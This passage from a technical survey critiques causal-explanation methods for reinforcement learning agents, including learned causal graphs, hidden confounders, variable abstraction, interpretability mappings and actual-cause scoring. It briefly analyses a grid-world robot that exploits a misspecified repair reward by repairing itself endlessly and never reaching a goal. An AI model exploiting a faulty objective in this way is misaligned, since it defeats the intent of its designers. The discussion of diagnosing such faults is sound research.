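4. Estimate the effect of j on i as f(1, x) − f(0, x), the difference in predicted change between a high and an average level of j, with the other variables x held fixed.
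5. Draw an arrow from j to i if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

A global graph summarises all the games. For a single situation, the program reuses the fitted trees to draw a local graph with a strength on each arrow.

Step 3 can produce false arrows because it leaves out the current level of variable i. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only the battery and the corridor, and the battery gains one level from recharging and loses one on a delivery. On trips with a blocked corridor the robot recharges 68% of the time, so the average change in battery level is 0.68 − 0.32 = +0.36. With a clear corridor it is −0.36. The program would therefore draw an arrow from the corridor to the battery, as if a blocked corridor charged it. Yu's rule holds the starting battery level fixed, which removes the effect completely because the robot always recharges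 on a low battery and never on a charged one.

The 95% rule can also remove true arrows. Zhang and colleagues compared graphs drawn with ranges of 90%, 95% and 99%. Going from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including the one from the agent's base to its workers and the one from the enemy's barracks to the enemy's Heavy units. Both arrows are true, because in MicroRTS only a base can produce workers and only barracks can produce Heavy units.

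### Predicting actions and measuring speed

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL by using the local graph to predict the agent's action. The program makes a prediction from each variable with an arrow into the action and combines the predictions according to the strengths of the arrows. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, followed by the time in seconds to build the global graph. PC and FCI are standard discovery algorithms based on conditional independence tests.

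| Environment | Variables | CausalXRL | Decision tree | Linear model | CausalXRL (s) | FCI (s) | PC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 20.9 |

CausalXRL predicts actions more accurately than the decision tree in three environments, by up to 5.7 percentage points, but less accurately in CartPole. However, the test set includes only the steps at which the graph had an arrow into the action, whereas a decision tree can make a prediction at every step. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many steps this excluded. If it excluded 30%, CausalXRL's 86.0% accuracy in MicroRTS-Lite would mean that the graph correctly predicts only 0.7 × 86.0% ≈ 60% of all the actions.

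They left out action influence models as a baseline because those models explain something else, the effects of single actions, which are hard to separate in MicroRTS. This is a good reason in MicroRTS, but not in CartPole or LunarLander, where a single agent takes one action at a time and Madumal and colleagues had already run the same kind of prediction test.

The speed comparison also omits Yu's method, the most relevant rival. PC and FCI have to search for the direction of the arrows and for sets of variables to hold fixed. Yu's method takes the direction from the order of events in time and needs only one test for each pair of variables, so PC's slowness does not show that Yu's method is slow. FCI also does extra work to allow for hidden common causes, which CausalXRL assumes do not exist.

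None of these scores measures whether the arrows are correct. A model can predict an action from variables that are merely correlated with it, and the decision tree does nearly as well without a causal graph.

### Loops in the learned graph

CausalXRL's graphs can contain loops. In one MicroRTS situation, the agent's Ranged and Heavy units each have a negative effect on the other, with a strength of −0.88 from Ranged to Heavy and −0.55 from Heavy to Ranged. In a structural causal model without loops, one finds the effect of an intervention by solving the equations in order, causes first, but the equations in a loop have no such order.

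Using separate copies of the variables for each time step removes the loop: more Ranged units now mean fewer new Heavy units at the next step, and more Heavy units now mean fewer new Ranged units. But anyone asking about the effect of Ranged units must then specify when the effect is measured and whether the intervention happens once or continues. If the two strengths are treated as changes per step on a common scale, adding one Ranged unit lowers the number of Heavy units by 0.88 after one step and 1.76 after two. After three steps, the drop is 2.64 if the number of Ranged units is held one above its usual level, but 3.07 if the unit is added once and the loop then runs, because the shortage of Heavy units has led to more Ranged units. The single number on the arrow is therefore right only for the first step. The length of a step also varies, because the program skips records in which nothing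 changed.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this loop as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce, which is plausible because both units cost two resources and come from the same barracks. But then the arrows depend on the agent's decisions, and another policy could produce different arrows in the same game. The graph has no separate nodes for actions, so a reader can't tell which arrows come from the rules and which from the agent's policy. The loop is also fragile, because both its arrows disappear when the 95% range becomes 99%.

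### What the agent never tried

In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the graph that Yu and colleagues learned has no arrow from workers to money. They explain that the agent had explored too little to reveal the effect. An analyst who didn't know the game couldn't tell whether the data had failed to reveal an effect or there was none.

The gap may even have sustained itself, because in this task the agent learned its policy from games simulated with the same causal model. Extra workers brought in no extra money in those games, so the agent had little reason to build them and collect the missing evidence. The graph would then correctly explain why this agent neglected workers, even though it was wrong about StarCraft.

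The LunarLander graph has a similar gap, with no arrows into the variable for whether the spacecraft is at rest. Yu and colleagues first attribute this to a policy that gave too few opportunities to discover the causes of resting, then conclude that resting is not an important consideration for the policy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because data too sparse to show what causes resting cannot show that the agent is indifferent to it, and the task rewards coming to rest.

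A policy with no randomness causes an extreme form of this problem. The delivery robot's action depends entirely on its starting battery level and corridor. To test for an arrow from the action to the final battery level, the program needs trips with the same starting level and corridor but different actions, and there are none. To test for an arrow from the starting level, it needs trips with the same action but different starting levels, and there are none of those either. The program would find no cause for the final battery level, even though the action completely determines it. The proof by Yu and colleagues does not rule this out, because the independence comes from a lack of variation in the data, which breaks the faithfulness assumption. The result therefore holds only for policies that vary their actions enough.

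Occasional random actions make it easier to learn the causal graph. Yu and colleagues added noise to the LunarLander policy when they collected their 150,000 samples, and *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that discovery gets harder as the share of random actions falls towards zero.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can make the same mistake as an analyst who infers the causal graph from the agent's data. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. Once it has learned to take one path after green and another after purple, its location reveals the signal. In data from this policy, the signal adds nothing to a prediction of the reward once the location is known, so an analyst using a conditional independence test would draw no arrow from signal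 to reward. But the signal does affect the reward, because an agent placed at the green goal would earn +1 if the signal were green and −1 if it were purple. The trained agents also learned to ignore the signal after choosing a path, so when ice pushed them onto the other path, they could no longer choose the correct goal.

Broader experience prevented this in some cases. An agent that learned from its last 100,000 steps coped with the ice, while one that learned from only its last 10,000 did worse. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but not in another task where the agent had to fetch a key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) finds that a common training technique, which scores each action relative to the average for the state, also reduces the problem. This technique changes what the agent learns but does not add the missing cases to an analyst's log.

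An agent that acts at random can take far too long to reach informative states. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes a state that the agent reaches only after n correct choices in a row. With two actions and n = 20, a random policy would succeed about once in a million attempts. In the paper's main experiment, food restores an agent's health, but the agent has usually picked up a key before it eats, and its food sensor sometimes shows food that isn't there. A model fitted to this data therefore predicts health best by using both keys and food. Data from a random policy, or from one trained on the game's own reward, very rarely gave the correct graph.

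Volodin and colleagues then rewarded the agent for reaching situations in which the causal model predicted badly. To earn this reward, the agent had to use up its key on a chest and then eat without a key, which showed that keys do not affect health. With this data, the program found the correct graph more often. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also create variation deliberately, by adding random disturbances to a trained policy's actions. They then fit a simplified causal model of how these disturbances change the total reward.

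### Hidden common causes

More data of the same kind cannot correct for a hidden common cause. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes acts at random, its log omits the time of day, and its next trip always falls at the same time of day as the present one. Among the trips on which the corridor was blocked and the robot acted at random, the corridor is blocked again on the next trip with probability 0.76 if the battery was low and 0.5 if it was charged, because trips with a low battery were probably in the evening. Yu's rule would draw a false arrow from the battery to the corridor's next state, and a longer log would make the evidence for it look stronger.

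Zhang and colleagues justify ignoring hidden causes by saying that their variables include all the relevant ones. They also add the game clock when fitting the trees, to avoid false arrows between things that happen at similar stages of a game. But their MicroRTS variables count units without recording where they are. An enemy force near the agent's base could reduce both its workers and its barracks, and the counts would not reveal the common cause.

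When several agents are learning, each agent's log may leave out what the others saw and did. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025) runs the PC algorithm on each agent's log separately and treats the agent's actions as interventions. But only actions chosen at random are interventions in Pearl's sense, because actions chosen by looking at the state still depend on their usual causes.

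When some variables are hidden, there may be no single correct graph to find. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which the agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical. The first always leads to outcome A and the second to outcome B. If the policy chooses the first state with probability p, the best prediction from the observation alone is A with probability p. A model that uses only the latest observation will therefore change whenever the policy does.

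### Agents that cancel out disturbances

The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption, which Yu and colleagues repeat, is that causal effects very rarely cancel out by coincidence. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, replies that control systems cancel effects by design. A thermostat, for instance, adjusts the heating to keep a room at a set temperature whatever the weather. In his simplest model,

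dO/dt = k(R − P) and P = O + D

where P is the temperature, R the set temperature, O the heating output, D the effect of the weather and k the speed of the response. Heating and weather are the only direct causes of the temperature. Yet in a simulation with k = 100, the temperature had a correlation of 0.002 with the heating and 0.043 with the weather, neither distinguishable from zero. Heating and weather, which have no direct arrow between them, had a correlation of −0.999. Small changes to the settings leave this pattern in place, and so does more data.

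Many trained agents are controllers of this sort. An agent that balances a pole pushes the cart to cancel out each disturbance, and the better it does this, the less the pole's angle varies with the pushes or the disturbances. So the data may give the least evidence about the variable that the agent controls most tightly.

Yu's rule would do better than a simple correlation here because it holds the other inputs fixed, and in the same weather, more heating makes the room warmer. But the rule needs accurate measurements. With exact figures for the weather, O + D has a correlation of 1 with the temperature. In Kennaway's noisy version, where about a tenth of the variance in D is unmeasured, the correlation drops to 0.13.

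### Effects within a time step

A log with one record per step cannot show the order of events inside a step. Suppose the delivery robot has a lamp that turns green when its battery is full. If charging takes less than one step, recharging, the full battery and the green lamp all fall into the same record. Yu's rule allows no arrows between outputs, so the graph would have arrows from recharging to both the battery and the lamp. It would predict the lamp correctly as long as the robot charges in the usual way. But if a technician put in a full battery by hand, the graph would not predict a green lamp, because it has no arrow from the battery to the lamp. CausalXRL has the same problem, since it relates present levels to changes by the next record.

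Records that are too far apart in time can also completely hide a relationship. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. If the voltage varies randomly and the recordings are further apart than the time over which it stays correlated with itself, voltage and current look like unrelated noise. An agent's log usually has one record per decision, and this interval may not suit the processes being explained.

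### Baselines in other recent work

The most informative check of a learned graph is to compare it with the true one, which requires an environment with known rules. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) makes this comparison for its own method and two others in simulated chemistry and manipulation tasks. One version of its method matched the true graph at a rate of about 90%. In the simplest chemistry task, where the true graph is a chain, an earlier method did as well as this version.

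*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses a much weaker baseline, comparing causal explanations only with random ones. It measures how much the importance of each state variable differs between similar states, and reports that causal explanations vary 82% less than random ones (96% less in CartPole and 68% less in LunarLander). Stability is also easy to achieve without causal knowledge, since a program that gave the pole's angle as the reason for every action in CartPole would have a variance of zero.

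## Choosing the variables of the model

Every graph described so far, whether a person drew it or a program learned it, starts from a list of variables that people chose. Madumal and colleagues describe StarCraft with nine variables. MicroRTS describes each square of a 16 × 16 grid with 27 features, including the type, team and health of any unit there, so one state contains 6,912 numbers. Zhang and colleagues replace these with their unit counts, which experts on such games suggested. Some reduction is unavoidable because nobody can follow a graph with thousands of nodes. But Zhang and colleagues list their reliance on experts' variables as a limitation, since suitable variables may not be available.

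An explanation can include only factors that the model has variables for. In MicroRTS, a Heavy unit does 4 points of damage and can attack only adjacent squares, and barracks have 4 hit points. A Heavy next to the enemy's barracks can therefore destroy them with one attack, while a Heavy in the far corner cannot attack them at all. The unit counts are the same in both cases, so if the agent attacks only in the first case, no graph of unit counts can explain why, however good the method used to draw its arrows.

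Merging several quantities into one variable causes a further problem, because a causal question about the merged variable may have no answer.

### Two battery cells

Suppose the delivery robot's battery has two cells, each holding up to 50 units of charge, and the robot recharges whenever either cell is below 10. An analyst records only the total charge. The intervention do(Total = 50) has no single effect on the robot's action, because there is more than one way to carry it out. The robot would set out if each cell held 25 units, but it would recharge if one held 45 and the other 5.

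If the total charge is below 20, at least one cell must be below 10, so the robot always recharges. If the total is 60 or more, neither cell can be below 10, so the robot never recharges. For totals in between, whether it recharges depends on how the charge is divided between the cells.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous when the value it sets leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causing. In their invented example, HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease and LDL cholesterol causes it, but researchers measure only the total:

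| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% have heart disease. Setting everybody's total to medium could cut this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 61%, which predicts neither result. A randomised trial would not reveal this, because it would test one particular drug or diet and give no sign that another way of reaching the same total would have the opposite effect.

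A robot's log can be misleading in the same way. If the two battery cells normally drain evenly, the robot always sets out when their total charge is 50, so the total predicts its action perfectly until one cell wears out.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers to an ambiguous question. For the robot, the first is to give the whole range: it may recharge or set out, depending on the cells. The second is to assign probabilities to the possible divisions. If all are equally likely, the robot recharges with probability 0.4, since the first cell is below 10 in a fifth of them and the second cell in another fifth. The third is "can't tell". The fourth, which they call misleading, is to give one outcome, such as "it would set out", without mentioning the other. A model with only the total and one equation for the action gives the fourth kind of answer.

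Ambiguity also undermines graphs learned from data. In the cholesterol example, HDL raises the risk of another disease from 20% to 90%. Given data on total cholesterol and the diseases, a discovery algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions reports that total cholesterol has no effect on this other disease. But raising total cholesterol by raising HDL will cause many more cases. If the algorithm allows for ambiguity, it reports instead that the effect cannot be determined.

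Merging variables is harmless when only their total affects the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines show this by changing their figures so that both medium combinations give a risk of 30%. The total then has a single effect on heart disease, though still not on the other disease. If the robot's range depends only on its total charge, the total is a good variable for explaining how far the robot gets but a bad one for explaining why it recharges.

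Adding a second variable can remove the ambiguity, but the answer then depends on which variable is added. As Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, an action counts as an intervention on one variable alone only if it leaves the model's other variables as they were. Say the cells hold 15 and 5, and somebody raises the total to 50:

| Variables in the model | What stays fixed | Cells afterwards | Action |
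|---|---|---|---|
| Total and difference | Difference of 10 | 30 and 20 | Sets out |
| Total and first cell | First cell at 15 | 15 and 35 | Sets out |
| Total and second cell | Second cell at 5 | 45 and 5 | Recharges |

Each pair of variables contains the same information about the battery. The effect of the total differs between pairs because "changing only the total" means something different in each.

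### A condition for coarse models

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a formal condition for a coarse model to preserve the causal relationships of a detailed one. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M_L is the detailed model, M_H is the coarse one, u is a setting of the noise variables and i is an intervention. The function τ summarises a detailed state, τ_U summarises a noise setting, and ω maps each detailed intervention to a coarse one. The equation must hold for every noise setting and every allowed intervention.

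For the robot, let τ add up the two cells and keep the action as it is. The test compares two interventions, one setting the cells to 25 and 25 and the other to 45 and 5:

1. Intervene, then summarise. The first intervention gives a total of 50 and a robot that sets out. The second gives a total of 50 and a robot that recharges.
2. Summarise, then intervene. Both interventions become do(Total = 50). With the same noise, the coarse model must give the same action both times.

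The coarse model is therefore wrong in at least one case, whatever equation it has for the action. Adding noise to the equation does not fix this, since the noise is the same in both cases.

If τ instead keeps the charge of the weaker cell, the two interventions become do(Weaker = 25) and do(Weaker = 5). The coarse rule "recharge if the weaker cell is below 10" gives the correct result for both, and for every other intervention that sets both cells. But the coarse model cannot represent charging the first cell to 45 and leaving the second alone, because the effect on the weaker cell depends on the second cell's charge. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example in which a coarse model sorts 99 voters into three groups. The model can represent the effect of a campaign advertisement on each group's vote, but it is unclear what intervention on a group would correspond to making voter 3 vote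 yes.

A variable that records only whether any cell is below 10 also satisfies the condition, but it makes the explanation for recharging little more than a restatement of the rule. If the model also has to predict the robot's range, the weaker cell's charge no longer satisfies the condition, because cells at 25 and 25 hold less total charge than cells at 45 and 25, even though the weaker cell is at 25 in both cases. So the condition can rule out a bad summary, but people still have to decide which outcomes the model should explain.

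The condition also means little if it covers too few interventions. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier and looser definition, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other if the noise is fixed and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Their stricter definitions derive ω from τ, so nobody can separately choose a convenient translation of the interventions.

### Learning variables from observations

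A program could in principle find the variables itself. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Volodin that learns hidden variables, and a sparse causal graph connecting them, from high-dimensional observations. They say it improves understanding of the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. Their own method needs a state already divided into named variables.

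Another approach is the concept bottleneck model, which forces a neural network to compute a set of human concepts first and to choose its output from those concepts alone, so its decisions really do depend on them. However, experts usually specify the concepts in advance. As Zhang and colleagues note, even methods that discover concepts automatically need people to group, prune and align the results.

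It may help to choose the outcome first and have the program search for variables relevant to that outcome. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) lists several methods that learn coarse models, including one by Kekić and colleagues that derives a causal model aimed at a chosen aspect of a system's dynamics. For the two-cell robot, a method aimed at recharging should ideally find the weaker cell, and one aimed at range should find the total.

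### Variables inside a network

All these variables describe the agent's situation. An analyst may also want to know which variables the policy network itself computes, for example whether anything inside it represents "some cell is below 10". Researchers have developed tests for this on small classifiers and language models. Like those models, a policy network turns inputs into outputs through layers of numbers, called activations, so the same tests could apply to it.

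The analyst first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using. For the robot, it could compute a variable Low, which is true if either cell is below 10, and then recharge if Low is true, detour if it is false and the corridor is blocked, and otherwise go straight. The test then combines two runs:

- In the base run, a cell is low and the corridor is blocked, so the robot recharges.
- In the source run, both cells are charged and the corridor is clear, so the robot goes straight.

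Replacing the value of Low in the base run with its value from the source run makes the algorithm output "detour", which neither run gives by itself. The analyst makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network also outputs "detour". The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted output.

It is hard to know which activations to swap because a trained network usually spreads a variable over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for the variable in a linear subspace of the activations. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. It learns the rotation that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

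Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. They report that no set of individual neurons matched this algorithm, but that rotating the network's activation space was enough to reveal a match.

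### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a restrictive kind of mapping, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction the test becomes empty. Any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it, under four further assumptions:

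- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations and every output can be produced by some pattern. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore send each swap to a pattern that gives the required output. The mapping then performs computation that the analyst attributes to the network. The robot's policy network, for example, would match both an algorithm that finds the weaker cell and compares it with 10 and one that checks the first cell and then the second.

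Their experiments go further than the theorem, since some of the networks could not do the task. With a flexible neural network as the mapping, they reached over 80% accuracy on the same-or-different task in a network with random, untrained weights. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm matched untrained models of every size near-perfectly, and it also matched the two smallest models, which never learned the task. With linear mappings, the match followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance much more closely as it trained.

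However, the flexible mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the mapping's training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. In practice, flexible mappings also failed to match one algorithm for the same-or-different task, with accuracy staying around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

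Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. In their view, a network may implement all these algorithms, but only some of them explain its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, if we explain how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by saying that the child judges them "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare arrows, and failure would count against the explanation. They cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how language models behave on new versions of a task.

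This seems the right test for an agent that will meet new situations, and the failure on new names shows it can reveal a bad mapping. But Geiger and colleagues also say that, for one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what anyone could demand beyond a match under interventions. An engineer investigating an accident might well demand more, because the mapping itself could have produced the match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

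Restricting the mapping to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that tracks an input feature and another that controls the output. Suppose the robot's policy network registers the time of day but never uses it, and a separate direction controls whether the robot recharges. A mapping could join the two, so that swapping in "evening" makes a fully charged robot recharge. The network would then pass the test for the rule "recharge in the evening", even though changing its clock input would not affect its actions. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a mapping exists whenever both directions exist and the activations are sufficiently well separated, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

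Sutter and colleagues found a realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for addition has a variable for carrying the one. Switching it off in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear mapping found two dimensions of the activations where swapping values changed the answer as predicted. When Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add. This is strong evidence against the carry variable, but it is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

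## Finding the causes of a decision

A causal graph shows what an action could depend on, but explaining a particular action requires working out which of those things it did depend on. Nashed, Mahmud, Goldman and Zilberstein proposed a method for this in 2022. It uses a model of how the agent picks its action, whereas action influence models describe what the action leads to. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the method, which takes its definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

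### Two graphs of the choice

The method has one graph for questions about the agent's situation and another for questions about its rewards and surroundings.

The feature graph runs from the state variables to the state, and from the state to the action. It has a yes-or-no node for each state, which is true when every variable has the value that belongs to that state, and another for each state-action pair. A delivery robot that reads only its battery and the corridor has four states and three actions, so the last layer of its graph has 12 nodes. The policy stays fixed and may be good or bad, so the graph suits any policy that an analyst can query, including a neural network.

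The planning graph runs from rewards and transition probabilities, through the values of states, to the action. Its main equation is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The agent takes the action with the largest sum. (The published equation for the action compares only the values of the next states and omits the immediate reward, presumably by oversight.)

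When the robot's battery was low, it recharged because recharging was worth 9 points and setting out was worth 5. It would have set out if its chance of running flat had been below 10% instead of 50%, because setting out would then have been worth more than 9. It would also have set out if recharging had carried a penalty of more than 4 points. The planning graph can identify both the risk of running flat and the penalty for recharging as causes of the decision.

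The analysis cannot identify the discount factor γ as a cause, because Nashed and colleagues put it in the "context", the list of background conditions that the analysis never varies. Whoever chooses the context therefore decides in advance what can count as a cause. Nashed and colleagues include γ there because people are unlikely to want it as an explanation. Yet if γ had been below 0.5, recharging would have been worth less than 5 points and the robot would have set out.

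The planning graph also describes only an agent that solves the Bellman equation, as planning programs do. Nashed and colleagues accept that questions about rewards and transitions don't work for a neural network, because its model of the world is not available in a readable form. For a trained network, the planning graph can justify an action but cannot explain why the network chose it.

### Weak causes and actual causes

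Under the but-for test, the simplest test of a cause, something is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. The low battery is a cause of the robot's recharging because the robot would not have recharged if the battery had been charged.

The but-for test fails when another condition would have led to the same decision. Suppose the robot also recharges whenever a storm warning is on, and on one trip the battery is low and the warning is on. The robot would still have recharged if either one had been true without the other, so neither passes the test, although the robot clearly had reasons to recharge.

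Halpern and Pearl let the analyst change other variables first. If the warning is off, the decision depends on the battery. Such a change is called a contingency.

Without a restriction on contingencies, too many things would count as causes. Suppose the robot detours if the corridor is blocked, or if the floor is wet and its parcel is fragile. Today the corridor is blocked, the floor is wet and the parcel is sturdy. If we imagine a clear corridor and a fragile parcel, the robot detours only if the floor is wet, so the wet floor would count as a cause. But this contingency replaces the real reason for the detour with another one. If we clear the corridor but leave the parcel sturdy, the robot goes straight. Halpern and Pearl therefore require the event to still occur whenever the supposed cause is in place and any part of the contingency is applied, which rules out the wet floor.

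Formally, X = x is a weak cause of an event φ if:

1. X = x and φ both hold in the actual case.
2. There are other variables W, values w for them and an alternative value x′ such that
 - (a) φ is false when X = x′ and W = w, and
 - (b) φ is true when X = x and any subset of W takes its values from w, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.

X may be a single variable or a set. X is an actual cause if it is a weak cause and no smaller part of it is also a weak cause. When the robot recharges on a low battery with the corridor blocked, the battery and corridor together are a weak cause, because changing both changes the action. They are not an actual cause, because changing the battery alone is enough to change the action.

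### MeanRESP and its score

Nashed and colleagues' main algorithm, MeanRESP, searches for weak causes and gives each a responsibility score. In the feature graph it works as follows:

1. Choose a feature, or a set of features, X.
2. Try it with no contingency, then with contingencies that set one other feature, then two, and so on.
3. Discard a contingency if applying any part of it changes the action while X keeps its actual value. This is condition (b).
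4. Under each remaining contingency, change X to every alternative value and count how often the action changes. This is condition (a).
5. Compute the score and stop at the first size of contingency that gives a positive one.

The score is

ρ = σ / (t (1 + β))

where β is the number of features in the contingency and t is the number of contingencies of that size, including the discarded ones. For each contingency that passes step 3, the program takes the number of alternative values of X that change the action and divides it by the number of values X can have. σ is the sum of these fractions.

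On one trip, the battery was low, the corridor was blocked and the robot recharged. With no contingency, the robot would have detoured if the battery had been charged. One of the battery's two values changes the action, so σ = 1/2 and the battery scores 0.5 / (1 × 1) = 0.5.

Clearing the corridor alone does not change the robot's decision, so the program tries contingencies that set the battery. With the battery low, clearing the corridor still makes no difference. With the battery charged, the robot detours before the corridor is cleared, so step 3 discards that contingency. Neither contingency works, so the corridor scores 0.

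The ranking is right, but the 0.5 is hard to interpret. A yes-or-no feature can't score more than 0.5, although the battery fully determined the decision, because the program divides by the number of possible values, including the actual one. If the log recorded the battery in ten levels and only the lowest counted as low, the same battery on the same trip would score 0.9.

Irrelevant features can also affect the score. In the storm example, the battery and the warning each score 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125 if they are the only features. Adding the corridor, which plays no part in the decision, doubles the number of contingencies to try and halves both scores to 0.0625. An older measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, 1 / (1 + |W|), where |W| is the size of the contingency, avoids both problems. It gives the battery 1 in the first example and 1/2 in the storm example, however many levels or features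 the log contains. Nashed and colleagues offer a variant that does not divide by the number of values, and see no reason from first principles to prefer either version.

MeanRESP also does not take the foil into account. Nashed and colleagues write the event as a fact together with a foil, such as "the robot recharged and did not go straight", but under a deterministic policy the second part follows from the first. The algorithm checks only whether the action changes, so it gives the same answer to "Why recharge rather than detour?" and "Why recharge rather than go straight?" One could instead count only changes that lead to the foil. For "rather than go straight", the battery would then score 0.125, and only under the contingency that the corridor is clear. The answer would then include the corridor again, as it should.

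### Causes in a grid world

Nashed and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated robot moving around a small grid with four goals. The robot's inputs are its location, the time left before it breaks down (0 to 5) and whether its square is normal, dangerous or a repair point. It can go up, left or right, or repair itself. It loses 10 points for breaking down or entering a dangerous square, and 1 point for an ordinary move. Its moves are reliable except at square (5,3). Going left from there has a 60% chance of leading towards goal 2, and otherwise leads towards goal 1. Going right almost always leads towards goal 3, but has a 1% chance of leading towards goal 4.

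These are four of their nine scenarios. In all four the robot goes left.

| Question about | Goals 1–4 worth | Repair worth | Causes found (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, at (4,3) with 2 steps to failure | 80, 90, −40, 100 | −1 | Time to failure (0.85), location (0.68), normal square (0.60) |
| Rewards, at (5,3) | 80, −50, −40, 100 | −1 | Goal 3 (0.55), goal 1 (0.30) |
| Rewards, at (5,3) | 80, −50, −40, 100 | 2 | Goal 3 (0.55) |
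| Transitions, at (5,3) | 80, 80, 70, 100 | −1 | Chance of goal 4 when going right (0.66) |

In the first row, the robot would have broken down on the direct route to goal 2, so the time to failure is a sensible main cause. In the fourth row, going left earns 80 at either goal, while going right earns 100 with probability p and 70 otherwise. If we ignore the penalty for moves, going right is better when p exceeds 1/3. That covers two thirds of the possible values of p, which agrees with the score of 0.66.

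The third row reveals a mistake in the rewards, which add 2 points for each repair instead of subtracting 1. The robot therefore goes to a repair point at (3,3) and repairs itself there repeatedly. It never visits goal 1, so goal 1 is no longer listed as a cause. If each repair takes one step, repairing forever is worth 2 / (1 − γ), which is more than the 80 points for goal 1 when γ exceeds 0.975.

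Nashed and colleagues present this as a good example of finding a badly specified objective. It does help, but the causes found do not include the faulty repair reward. The robot still goes left when that reward is set back to −1 (second row), so the reward did not cause the move in the way the causes in the table did. An engineer would have to notice that goal 1 was missing and work out why. Asking why the robot keeps repairing itself should lead to the fault more directly.

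In the second row, whether goal 2 counts as a cause depends on the range of values that the program tries. Going left is worth roughly 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 80 = 2, and going right 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6. Goal 2 would have to be worth less than about −118 before going right became better. Nashed and colleagues let rewards vary only between −100 and 100, so goal 2 is not a cause, but it would be with a range from −150 to 150.

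The printed algorithm can give a feature with six values a score of at most 5/6 (0.83), so the 0.85 for time to failure must come from another version, perhaps one based on sampling. To score "normal square", the program also has to evaluate states with a repair point or a danger at (4,3), where the map has neither. A planner that has solved every combination of features has already computed an action for such states, but a network trained only on the real map might do anything in them.

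### Costs and shortcuts

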